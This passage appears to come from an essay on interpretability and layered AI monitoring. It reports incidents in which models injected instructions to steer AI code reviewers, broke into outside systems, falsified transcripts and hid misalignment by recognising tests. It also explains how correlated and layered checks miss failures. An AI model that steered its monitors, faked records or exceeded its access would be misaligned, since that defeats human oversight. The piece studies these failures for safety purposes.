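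A model can also interfere with several checks at once. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight other runs from the UK incident, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to insert instructions to steer the reviewer. In another incident in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board. METR, one of the two investigating organisations, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's report doesn't mention activations, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query the main model afterwards.

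Assessors can measure the dependence between two checks by planting failures. If they plant 500 and each check misses 100, they should expect both checks to miss about 20 of the same failures if the checks are independent. If both miss 60, the pair misses 12% of the planted failures, three times the rate expected under independence. This only measures dependence for the kinds of failure assessors know how to plant.

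The same problem arises when a safeguard has repeated chances to work. One of Anthropic's internal research models attacked outside systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 94% of runs would stop within 500 actions. If the decisions were perfectly correlated, 94.5% of runs would never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

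### Why two interpretability teams changed direction

Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards this practical kind of assessment. Google DeepMind's team no longer aims mainly to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were disappointed with progress and that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over long tasks. More capable models also show more behaviour worth investigating. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

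Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders didn't beat it, although the field had spent years working on them. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from suppressing test awareness or from side effects of the steering.

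In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected causes, but probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want. This fits the order of work above, since learned features are most useful in the second step, when the cause is unknown, and probes are more useful for reading or monitoring for a particular belief.

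Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Investigators need to know what models were "thinking" during incidents, and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic uses such tools in production monitors, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

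OpenAI also reads activations as part of its internal monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

Using methods in layers saves money but can increase the number of misses. If a reviewer sees only the cases that a probe flags, a failure is caught only when both the probe and the reviewer catch it. If each independently misses 20% of failures, together they miss $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%. They would miss only 4% if both checked every case and either could raise the alarm. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, a simple scan for signs of internet access reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then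 reviewed. The search found no new cases of similar severity, but Claude could find only cases that the first scan had passed on. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

### The case for understanding the whole network

Some researchers think this change of direction gives up too much. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements, which could substantially reduce AI risks even if nobody solves alignment completely. A long-standing critic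 of mechanistic interpretability said the field's disappointment had been foreseeable.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to comparing interpretability methods on practical tasks. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that use only its outputs, so these comparisons favour whatever improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. The essay also criticises natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had, of the kind a monitor is supposed to detect.

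This argument is strongest where every check shares a blind spot. More monitors of the same kind won't remove it, whereas a complete account of the network could reveal a mechanism that no test had triggered. But Nanda and colleagues describe serious obstacles to such an account. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and networks can compensate when researchers disable one part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. An agent's behaviour also depends on random sampling, its tools and many rounds of interaction. The DeepMind team can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and calls it "one bet among several". Without a complete account, assessors can only search for shared blind spots and state any that remain as assumptions.
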